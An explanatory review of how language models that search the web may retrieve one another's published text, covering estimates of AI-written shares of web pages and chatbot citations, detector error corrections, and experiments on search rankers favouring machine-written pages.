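# Feedback loops among language models that retrieve each other's text from the web

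## What is the loop, step by step?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and can now search the web before they answer. People post a lot of chatbot text online. The same chatbot, or a competitor's, may later find that text in a search and draw on it for a new answer, which someone may also post. Researchers study this feedback loop because each pass could make the answers less varied, until many models and web pages give the same few answers.

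### One question, once around

The loop is easiest to follow with a question that has no single right answer. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) suggests asking who the best NBA player of all time is. (Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that Druck and Smith both work at Graphite, a firm that advises companies on their visibility in AI search.) If you ask a chatbot this many times, it will probably mention Michael Jordan and LeBron James every time, but Larry Bird and Hakeem Olajuwon only occasionally.

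The answers vary because of sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the answer so far is "Jordan, James and", and the model gives Bird 60%, Olajuwon 30% and all other players combined 10%. About three runs in ten will pick Olajuwon. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the answer in those runs will give reasons for choosing Olajuwon.

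Next, a blogger who happened to get the Olajuwon version asks the model to turn it into an article and publishes it. (Druck and Smith imitate this step by instructing a model to expand an answer into an online article without changing the answer.) Readers see one firm list, with no sign that the next run might have included Bird. If the same model later retrieves this article, the article is a self-authored reference, meaning a document the model wrote from its own earlier answer.

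The blogger could also have taken the list from the chatbot and written every sentence by hand. Druck and Smith note that this puts the same substance online, and that a detector of machine-written prose would miss it. People also choose which drafts to publish. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, describes public text as the product of a mixed system in which models draft, humans choose, and automated ranking and moderation then determine what stays visible. So a filtered selection of what models write enters the shared pool, the documents that models draw on and add to.

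Next, a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, fetches the article, and a search engine indexes it so that it can find it again quickly. Older indexes mostly match words. Many newer ones use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, arranged so that texts of similar meaning are close together. The embedding of an article on "basketball's greatest ever" is therefore close to that of the NBA question, even though the two share hardly any words. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built this kind of index by cutting Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computing an embedding for each.

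Ranking decides which of the indexed texts the model gets. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the question x gets an embedding q(x), each chunk z has an embedding d(z), and the score of a chunk is the inner product of the two: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. The scores become probabilities by the rule

p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)).

If three chunks score 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the shares are roughly 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The system keeps only the top few chunks (five or ten in the training runs), so a chunk that narrowly misses the cut has no effect on the answer. Commercial search engines also use other signals, and their operators do not publish exactly how they rank pages.

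A second model, from another company, now gets the question. Its software runs the search and places the retrieved passages in the model's input, or context window, which is the text the model can use while it writes. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis and colleagues joined the passages to the question. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while it answers, though Lewis and colleagues did fine-tune the parts of their system to work together beforehand. They called the weights "parametric memory" and the index "non-parametric memory". The advantage of the index was that an operator could update the system's information by swapping in a newer one. The term RAG is now used more loosely. Druck and Smith apply it to any use of web search, including "agentic" search, where the model chooses when to search and which results to open.

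Retrieval also lets the model cite sources. Each passage comes with a label, which the model can attach to a claim and the chatbot then shows as a link. A citation doesn't prove that the page led to the claim, because the model might have made the same claim without it.

Suppose the second model tends to name Bird when it answers without searching. With the Olajuwon article in its input, it becomes more likely to name Olajuwon. Suppose it does, and a second site publishes the answer. A third search can now find two pages that favour Olajuwon, which look like two separate opinions but both trace back to a single random draw.

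Part of this loop is already easy to see on the web. In October 2025, Elon Musk's xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Fortune (2025) counted 885,279 articles within days of the launch, many of them citing Wikipedia. Other companies' chatbots then began to use Grokipedia. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites an analysis by the search-marketing firm Ahrefs that found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Grokipedia's text has also appeared in Claude's answers, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*. So one model rewrites human-edited text, and other models cite its version. The Ahrefs count doesn't cover whether those answers are then published on the web, which would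 close the loop.

### Two channels and their speeds

The steps so far describe retrieval coupling, in which the second model picks up the first one's text only while answering. The other route is training coupling, in which the first model's text enters the second model's training data and changes its weights. *Recursive InPainting (RIP)* (2024), a study of image models, drew much the same distinction early on: newer models may train on AI output from the internet, and other models may also process it repeatedly without training.

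Training coupling arises from the way companies ordinarily build models. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the published documentation and described three stages. Developers pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, much of it scraped from the web, then fine-tune it to behave as they want, and later update it with a mix of old data and newer scrapes. The newer scrapes contain text that other companies' models have written in the meantime. Evidence for the last stage is limited because documentation after 2023 mostly doesn't list training sources.

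Website owners can see the two channels in their server logs. OpenAI runs one crawler for search, OAI-SearchBot, and another for training, GPTBot. If the blogger allows the first and blocks the second, ChatGPT might use the Olajuwon article in its answers without GPTBot collecting it for training. If the blogger allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Anthropic lists three robots: one collects data for model development, one serves search, and one fetches pages when a user asks for them.

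The channels run at very different speeds. OpenAI tells site owners that a change to robots.txt, the file that lists which crawlers may visit, can take about 24 hours to affect search results. This suggests that retrieval coupling can close within days, although it doesn't measure how soon a new article reaches an answer. Training coupling usually takes months, because a company must collect new data, train a model on it and release the model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes retraining on generated text as a "much slower clock" than those governing a single model's training and writing.

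Retrieval and training differ in more than speed. One article among ten retrieved passages is a tenth of what the model reads for an answer, while the same article is a negligible share of billions of training documents. Druck and Smith give this as a reason to expect stronger effects from retrieval. But retrieval coupling is easy to undo, because removing a page from the index keeps it out of the next answer unless copies survive. What a model learns in training stays in its weights and also affects answers for which it never searches, and the model cannot trace those answers to a particular training document.

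Two models can also agree without any coupling. Vu and colleagues point out that training sets overlap heavily, with many developers listing Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages) and Wikipedia among their sources. Models trained on the same human sportswriting would both name Jordan even without exposure to each other's output.

### Two kinds of diversity

The loop can make answers more alike in two ways, and either can happen without the other. It can reduce between-model diversity, which is how much the typical answers of different models differ, or within-model diversity, which is how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary from sample to sample.

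Three models can give the same overall mix of answers in different ways. In the first case, one model always answers Jordan, another always James, and the third always Olajuwon. In the second, every model names each player a third of the time. Each name makes up a third of the combined answers in both cases, so someone who saw only those answers could not tell the cases apart. But a person who uses only one chatbot would get the same name every time in the first case, while in the second they could get the other names by asking again.

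Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, measure this with embeddings. They ask each model the same question many times, average the embeddings of its answers, and compute the distance between those averages. In the basketball example, suppose the embedding of Jordan is (1, 0, 0), James is (0, 1, 0) and Olajuwon is (0, 0, 1). If each model always names its own favourite, any two models' averages are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If all three models name each player equally often, every average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the distance is zero.

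Squared distances have the convenience that they add up. Take the average squared distance of a model's answers from that model's own average as the within-model part, and the average squared distance of the models' averages from the overall average as the between-model part. With equally many answers from each model, the two sum to the variety of the whole pile:

| Case | Between models | Within models | Whole pile |
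|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own fixed answer | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| All models vary in the same way | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All models always answer Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Convergence is a fall in the between-model column over time, and homogenisation is a fall in the last column, however it happens. A move from the top row to the middle one is complete convergence without homogenisation, and each model's own answers become more varied. This could happen if three models with fixed favourites read one another's articles and began to mention all three players. In a move from the middle row to the top one, each model settles on a single answer and the models' answers become less alike, but the combined pile of answers looks the same as before.

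Two models can behave differently, though, even when their answers have the same average. For example, on a scale of opinions about Bitcoin from −1 (doomed) to 1 (certain to rise), a model that always answers 0 has the same average as one that answers −1 half the time and 1 the other half. The distance between their averages is zero, so telling them apart requires comparing the spread of their answers too.

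Less variety is fine when a question has one right answer. If models are asked who won the 2024 Super Bowl, they should all give the same answer, as in the bottom row, provided it names the right team. Uniform answers are a concern for questions like the basketball one, where informed people disagree and a single answer would misrepresent their views.

### From one model to many

Model collapse, the older worry, is the loss of variety and accuracy in a model that developers train repeatedly on generated data. Each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous one's output. Rare material drops out of the sample, so the next model cannot learn it. Druck and Smith illustrate the sampling part with a die. In ten rolls, there is about a 16% chance of never seeing a 2. If no 2 appears and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again.

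The 2023 and 2024 work that made the term familiar mostly studied a single model fed its own output. The usual reference is Ilia Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Nature*. But the web holds the output of many models. In 2024, *Recursive InPainting* already listed whether a loop contains one model or several among the factors that affect its stability. The following year, Vu and colleagues analysed several developers training on shared generated data, and Wang and colleagues simulated models that read from and post to one shared pool.

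By 2026 the network of models had become the main object of study. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) uses the mathematics of infectious disease to describe how contaminated text infects models, which then pass the infection back to the text. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use an interaction graph, a diagram with weighted links showing which models consume which others' output. They observe that most earlier work on several models had considered only two or relied on heavily simplified interactions.

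Each of these studies covers part of the loop. Vu and colleagues study training, as do Wei and colleagues. Wang and colleagues study retrieval by different models, but their models draw texts from the pool at random instead of ranking them. Druck and Smith include a ranked search, but in their simulations each model retrieves only its own articles and the original web pages. They list one model retrieving another's articles as future work.

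## How much of the text that models retrieve was written by models?

Published estimates range from about 7% to 88%, mostly because they measure different things. Some researchers count every page a crawler can reach, some only new pages, and some only the pages that chatbots cite. Cited pages are the closest to the text models retrieve, though a model may also read pages it doesn't cite.

All the estimates rely on detectors, programs that classify a text as human-written or model-written from its wording. Several of these studies use detectors from the company Pangram, which trains them on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Another detector, Binoculars, uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable.

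### Pages on the web

Researchers often sample the web using Common Crawl, which leaves out pages behind logins and many behind paywalls. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), used Pangram's open model to check 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. The model flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages as written or substantially edited by AI. Across the 2026 samples, the flagged share was 9.4% on .com sites, 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov.

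Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive and open detector but got a much higher estimate, with 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot containing AI-generated or AI-edited text. Among pages only in English, they estimated 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure. Their estimates were about 6% each for .edu and .gov, compared with 29.5% for .com. They used 5.1 million pages going back to 2019, ran Binoculars as a second detector on pages with English text, and corrected for both detectors' errors.

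### What a detector's mistakes do to the share

A detector's false positives inflate the measured share of AI text most when the true share is low. Suppose models wrote 50 pages out of 1,000, a true share of 5%. A detector that catches all 50 but also wrongly flags 1% of the 950 human pages adds 9.5 false alarms. The measured share is then 5.95%, and about one flagged page in six is human. *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) gives a false-positive rate of 4.2% for Surfer, the detector behind Graphite's 2025 count of AI articles. At that rate, there would be about 40 false alarms and a measured share of 9%, nearly double the true share. If models had written 500 of the 1,000 pages, the measured share would be 52.1%, close to the true 50%.

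Detectors also miss machine-written pages, which pushes the measured share down. If m is the measured share, f the false-positive rate and s the proportion of machine-written pages that the detector catches, the true share is

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, so its false positive rate is roughly 0.01. Visokay and colleagues estimated that the same detector, at their settings, catches about 72.5% of fully machine-written English text. Correcting for both error rates gives (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01), or 12.6%, so Pew's headline figure of 10% is probably too low.

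Pew's smallest shares may instead be too high, because the detector can flag pages that people wrote. The 0.8% for .gov is about five pages out of 669. For early 2021, the detector flagged 0.4% of .gov pages, and at that rate it would flag about three of the 669 even if models had written none of them.

The correction still leaves a wide gap between 12.6% and 32.8%. Part of it probably comes from which pages the two teams counted. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with under 500 characters of main text, about 42% of what Common Crawl had captured, including many login and navigation pages. Pew doesn't mention a minimum length in its methodology. The teams also set the detector differently. It scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and Pew flagged anything at 0.2 or above. At the cut-off Visokay and colleagues chose, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022,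 which suggests a looser setting that catches more light AI editing but also raises more false alarms. They then subtract the false alarms statistically.

That subtraction matters a lot for some kinds of page. The open Pangram model flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, apparently because of their site templates. It caught only 36% of the machine-written samples in a benchmark of text in other languages. An uncorrected count would therefore overstate AI text on bilingual pages and could badly understate it on Japanese pages, for example. The 24% figure is the better estimate for the web as a whole, but it depends heavily on these error rates, and the team had no benchmark for many of the languages in its sample.

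### New pages

AI-generated text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, because much of the web predates ChatGPT. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford sampled English pages by the month in which the Wayback Machine first archived them. They ran a Pangram detector on each page's longest paragraph, skipping pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

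Pew also reports 35%, for pages in its July 2026 sample that were published after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of the pages in a Pew sample carry a publication date, so this figure comes from at most about 1,500 pages. Those pages may be unusual, since news sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than local businesses do. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' figure is also less exact than it looks, because Pew's pages were published over three and a half years and theirs in a single month.

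Graphite, which counts only articles, finds a higher share of AI writing. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), AI's share of new articles reached 36% in the first year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% in the second, and has stayed near 50% since about January 2025.

The machine-written share of all pages can rise even if the machine-written share of new articles stays steady. For example, if a web of 1,000 pages has 100 machine-written ones and gains 200 new pages, half of them machine-written, the overall share rises from 10% to about 17% (200 of 1,200). Visokay and colleagues find that the machine-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

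Dolezal and colleagues also used embeddings of the pages to check whether the new text is less varied. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were (an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall. Topic could explain some of this. If people mostly use models for shopping guides and how-to articles, those pages would resemble each other whoever wrote them. The team found no statistically significant link between AI text and uniformity of style.

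### Pages that chatbots cite

A chatbot gets its pages through a search engine, so search results are closer to what it reads. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) judged whole sites from 15 pages each. It classed 13.6% of the sites that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to queries in 2025 as mostly machine-written. The figure covers only sites with 15 pages of usable English prose, which were under a third of the sites in the results.

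*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) estimated how many of the pages that chatbots cite are AI-generated. The two Northwestern University researchers put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using the same web interfaces as ordinary users. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 73% of them. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed 16% of the pages with extractable text as AI-generated.

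The share of cited pages flagged as model-written was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it is 765 flagged pages divided by all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't get. If they got the text of ChatGPT's pages at the average rate, its share would be about 10%.

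Allaham and Diakopoulos ran Pangram on 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it did not flag 31% of them. If Pangram missed the same share of AI-written text everywhere and never flagged human-written text, the true AI-written share would be about 23% instead of 16%. But 23% may be too high, because some of the 105 articles may have been written by people, and Pangram flagged all 200 texts that the researchers generated themselves.

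Druck and Smith found far more AI text in ChatGPT's citations, with a share of 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since most of theirs compare products, businesses or places, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", and many come from Graphite's prompt-tracking tool or popular search keywords. Marketers compete over these questions, and Axios notes that companies already publish pages designed to get chatbots to cite them. On more general questions, such as how to improve your personal branding, the share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. In the Northwestern sample, by contrast, government sites made up a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited domains.

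The studies also differ in what they count as AI text. Druck and Smith used the detector GPTZero and counted a page as AI if the result was "AI" or "Mixed", so a page that someone wrote and then polished with a chatbot could count. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out Pangram's "Possibly AI" category because they couldn't tell whether it meant joint authorship or low confidence in the detection. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* uses the loosest rule and gets the highest number, reporting that 87.8% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews are "at least AI-assisted".

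Graphite advises on AI search, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its earlier *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* put the AI share of articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity much lower, at 18%. Axios reported that number in October 2025, only three months before Druck and Smith collected their first batch, so the difference is more likely to come from a change of method than from a real doubling. The rise from January to June 2026 is more credible, because Druck and Smith used the same questions both times and the increase is too large to be explained by sampling error.

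| Pages counted | AI share | What counts as AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages in Common Crawl, July 2026 | 10% | Written or substantially edited, uncorrected | Bestvater and colleagues |
| All pages with enough text in Common Crawl, August 2026 | 24% | Generated or edited, corrected | Visokay and colleagues |
| New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% | Generated or assisted | Dolezal and colleagues |
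| Pages cited by four chatbots on politics, health and the environment | 16% | "Likely" or "Highly Likely" AI | Allaham and Diakopoulos |
| Pages cited by ChatGPT, mostly on product and business comparisons, June 2026 | 42.7% | AI or mixed | Druck and Smith |

The machine-written pages that chatbots cite come mostly from obscure sites. In the Northwestern data, the 25 most-cited domains supplied only 2.9% of these pages. Visokay and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group and 11.6% in the highest-ranked group. So a chatbot that searches widely to answer a niche question will probably retrieve more machine-written text than one that uses only Wikipedia and government pages.

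### Which model wrote the page?

None of these figures shows which model wrote a page. Suppose a detector classifies 40% of the pages that ChatGPT cites as machine-written. If ChatGPT wrote all of those pages, it is retrieving its own text, and its answers may become less varied. If Claude, Gemini and Grok wrote them, ChatGPT may become more like those models, while its answers could even become more varied.

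In an interaction graph, each share is the total weight of the links running into one model, and describing the network requires knowing how that total is divided among the links. Allaham and Diakopoulos provide four totals, one for each chatbot, but a graph of just those four chatbots has 16 possible links, including one from each chatbot to itself. Even knowing which model wrote each page wouldn't be enough to count self-authored references, since an article that ChatGPT wrote from a human's notes wouldn't qualify.

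The detectors in these studies label text as human, AI or sometimes mixed, but don't identify which model wrote it. They also detect some models' writing better than others'. He and Govindan note that the inexpensive open detectors they used fail to identify text from the newest models, so even the totals for AI text may overrepresent older models. Site owners rarely disclose that they use AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a disclosure and found none. Grokipedia is an exception, since xAI says that Grok writes it.

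Detectors also classify text by its prose, but the feedback loop depends on its substance. A detector can miss a chatbot's list that a blogger has written up by hand. It may also flag an article in which a sportswriter came up with an original list and had Claude tidy the sentences, even though the article is fresh human text, meaning new writing whose substance doesn't come from a model's answer. A count of flagged pages can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of how much models learn from each other's answers, even after correcting for the detector's error rates.

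## Do search systems favour machine-written pages?

In many experiments, though not all, search systems rank machine-written text above human-written text with similar content. Researchers call this tendency source bias. Its strength, and sometimes its direction, depends on how developers trained the system and on what the pages are like. If commercial search engines have this bias, chatbots will read more machine-written text than its share of the web would suggest.

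### How a ranking system scores a page

The simplest method is keyword ranking. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a page points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. If 100 pages in a collection of a million contained "Olajuwon" and 100,000 contained "player", BM25 would weight the two words at about ln(1,000,000/100) = 9.2 and ln(1,000,000/100,000) = 2.3. Each repetition of a word adds fewer points than the last. With typical settings and a page of average length, a second "Olajuwon" raises that word's points by 37.5%, and no number of mentions can raise them to more than 2.2 times the original. Longer pages get fewer points for the same number of mentions.

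Apart from length, BM25 scores a page only on which words it uses, so a preference for machine-written pages has to come from vocabulary. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, using eight collections of human-written documents. They had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, rewrite the documents and GPT-4 rewrite the queries. BM25 and three other keyword methods tended to rank the human versions higher for human queries and the machine versions higher for GPT-4's queries. Chatbots often write their own search queries, so even plain keyword search could lead them to read more machine-written pages.

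Embedding-based ranking compares meanings by scoring each page with an inner product, as in Lewis and colleagues' system, but an embedding also reflects a text's style. Suppose two articles make the same case for Olajuwon and each scores 3 points for content, but one has smoother prose, and training happened to link smooth prose with relevance. If that adds 0.1 points, the smoother article will always rank first, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gap.

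A language model can also rank pages by reading them. This is slow, so search systems usually use BM25 or embeddings to select perhaps 100 candidates, which the model then reorders. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The software can prompt the model to judge whether a passage answers the query and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. It can show the model two passages at a time, prompt it to choose the more relevant one, and score each passage by how often the model chooses it. Or it can give the model a whole list to put in order. The model reads the full text, so a passage's fluency, completeness and resemblance to the model's own writing could all affect the ranking.

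### The first experiments

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, introduced the term source bias. They took 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages and had Llama 2 rewrite each one. Then they mixed the originals with the rewrites, so that every human text competed with a machine-written twin. Annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection and found the twins equally relevant in all the pairs of abstracts and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs. (The annotators were the authors and their colleagues, but they didn't know which text was which.)

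For the abstracts, BM25 put a relevant human text first for 26.7% of queries and a relevant machine text first for 21.0%. The top text was irrelevant for the rest. Contriever, an embedding-based ranker, put relevant machine texts first more often than relevant human ones (31.0% against 24.0%). The gap was widest for monoT5, a language model that reordered BM25's top 100, with 39.7% for machine texts and 19.7% for human ones.

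The bias was much weaker when the scores covered more than first place. Dai and colleagues scored how high the relevant texts of each kind ranked. For Contriever, the human and machine scores differed by 25.5% of their average when only first place counted, but by 5.5% when the top five counted, probably because both versions of a text often made the top five. A chatbot that reads five or ten passages would then see both versions. Source bias would change its input mainly when it pushed a human-written page just below the cut-off.

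Dai and colleagues tested a fixed collection, whereas Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, added models' answers to theirs. They took 200 factual questions from each of four datasets, had five models (including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) answer each question from memory, and added the answers to the searchable text. With BM25, the machine-written texts took between 20% and 58% of the top five places, depending on the dataset. With BGE, an embedding-based ranker, they took 81% to 86%. In each later round, the models answered again with the retrieved texts in their input, and the team added those answers too. By the tenth round, human-written texts held less than 10% of the top 50 places on every dataset.

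The overlap in three-word phrases among the top five results also rose, then levelled off. On two of the datasets, the share of questions with the right answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first round and the last. The models' accuracy hardly changed, because most of the loss was in questions they already got wrong. By the tenth round, the retrieved texts almost never contained the right answer to those questions, so the models had little chance of correcting their answers.

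There are two reasons to read the ranking results cautiously. First, Chen and colleagues' models wrote their texts to answer these exact questions, while the human texts were general passages, so the machine texts may have ranked higher because they were more relevant. For one dataset, adding the first five answers raised the share of questions with a right answer in BM25's top five from 62.5% to 82%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real relevance could explain some of the preference. Second, the fall in the human texts' share to below 10% is partly due to the number of machine texts added. Five models adding one answer each for ten rounds produce 50 texts on every question, enough to fill the top 50. A ranker that ignored style and rewarded text on the exact question would still have pushed out most of the human texts.

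### Where the preference comes from

One explanation is that rankers overrate predictable text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the words in a text, and it is usually lower for machine-written text. Many embedding-based rankers start as language models that learned to fill in missing words, and developers then train them to match queries with pages. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, for a simplified ranker, these two kinds of training push the weights in similar directions. A ranker might therefore score a predictable page higher even when it is no more relevant than other pages.

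To test this, they had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the word choice is). Lower temperatures produced more predictable rewrites, and an embedding-based ranker called ANCE scored those rewrites higher on average. They then estimated the effect of perplexity for six rankers on three datasets. Sixteen of the 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction, but only ten were statistically significant. The method in effect divides the gap in score between the machine and human versions by the gap in perplexity, so it overstates the effect of perplexity if the machine versions also score higher because they are shorter or better organised.

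Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the perplexity explanation on pairs of human texts and their machine-written counterparts. They measured each text's predictability with a word-prediction component attached to the ranker itself, then checked whether the ranker gave the more predictable text in each pair the higher score. It did so about half the time, as would happen by chance. For Contriever on the scientific abstracts, it did so in only 42.2% of pairs.

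Xion and Nejdl blame the training data instead. Developers often train rankers on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of search queries and passages that people marked as relevant. Before this training, Contriever ranked the human versions of the abstracts higher, by 19.9% on Dai and colleagues' first-place measure, but afterwards it ranked the machine versions higher, by 25.5%. When Xion and Nejdl trained four rankers on human-written Wikipedia passages instead, all four ranked the human versions of those passages higher. Training Contriever on Llama 2's rewrites of the passages made it rank the machine versions higher.

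However, the effect of training on MS MARCO is less uniform than Xion and Nejdl suggest. They tested four rankers on two datasets, and seven of the eight combinations favoured machine text after the training. But in three of the eight, the ranker had favoured machine text far more strongly before it.

A larger test supports the link to training. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 rankers on 14 datasets. Five of the rankers came from a family trained heavily on human relevance labels, and all five ranked machine text higher on every dataset. General-purpose embedding models, which learn from a broader mix of data, gave mixed results. GTE favoured machine text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

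Huang and colleagues think rankers learn a shortcut from the relevance labels. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest of the collection and to use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A ranker that learns to tell relevant passages from the rest can therefore also learn to favour machine-like style.

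Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the irrelevant examples in training. In one version, these were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so style no longer separated the relevant examples from the irrelevant ones. On a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five) to 1 (only human text), the average bias was −0.023, compared with −0.097 for the usual training. But the less biased rankers were also less accurate, and the researchers say they can't rule out other differences between the training sets.

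Predictability can explain at most a small part of this shortcut. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score was never stronger than −0.033, which corresponds to about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

The shortcut may also have little to do with whether a machine wrote the page. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) reports that rankers trained on human labels favour comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics over niche, fragmentary or highly technical pages, whatever the query. That description seems to fit a typical chatbot article, but also an encyclopedia entry. A search engine with this preference would make unusual pages harder to find even if people had written the whole web.

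Some tests find no source bias. Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs. RankT5, a language-model ranker that also learns from relevance labels, gave most rewrites nearly the same score as the original, and the few larger changes were increases about as often as decreases. A stronger Gemini model didn't rate the rewrites as more relevant either. The RankT5 result conflicts with Dai and colleagues' result for monoT5, which is built on the same family of models. The two teams used different passages and different models to rewrite them, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

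Most of these experiments use openly available rankers that are several years old, and many rely on rewrites by Llama 2, a model from 2023. They show that source bias can happen, but not how much of it Google or Bing has. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare the machine-written share of the pages that could answer a query with the machine-written share of the results. The count of machine-written sites in Bing's results by He and Govindan gives only the second share.

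### One machine-written page at a time

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, controlled both numbers. The researchers, who work at the South Korean search company Naver, sampled 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and used Google to find ten web pages for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 articles per query, each based on a random selection of the ten originals. They prompted it to act as a specialist in search optimisation and to include rare keywords from the original pages. Over 20 rounds, they added the articles one at a time to each query's ten originals, raising the synthetic share of the pool from zero to two thirds.

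Yu and colleagues ranked the pages once with BM25 and once with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also answered each query from the top ten pages and cited the ones it used. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers against MS MARCO's reference answers. Yu and colleagues then compared the share of synthetic pages in the pool with their share of the top ten (the exposure share) and of the cited pages (the citation share).

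| Synthetic share of pool | Ranker | Exposure share | Citation share | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 0% | Language model | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | BM25 | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| 33% | Language model | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | BM25 | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 50% | Language model | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | BM25 | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
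| 67% | Language model | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

If a page's author didn't affect its rank, the exposure share would match the pool share. When half the pool was synthetic, a synthetic page was about twice as likely as an original to appear in BM25's top ten and about three times as likely to appear in the language model's. When two thirds of the pool was synthetic, it was about twice as likely to appear in either. Exposure rose to 80% because the pool then held twice as many synthetic pages as originals, not because the rankers' preference grew. The 33% rows understate the preference because the pool had only five synthetic pages per query, which could fill at most half of the top ten.

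Some of the preference was probably justified, because GPT-5-mini judged 67% of the synthetic pages correct, against 52% of the originals, and a good ranker should place correct pages higher. With ten pages of each kind, a query has on average 6.7 correct synthetic pages and 5.2 correct originals. If a ranker filled the top ten with correct pages regardless of who wrote them, roughly 56% would be synthetic (6.7 out of 11.9). With 20 synthetic pages, it would be about 72%. The exposure shares in the experiment were higher, at 68% and 76% with ten synthetic pages and about 80% with 20, so correctness seems to explain only part of the gap.

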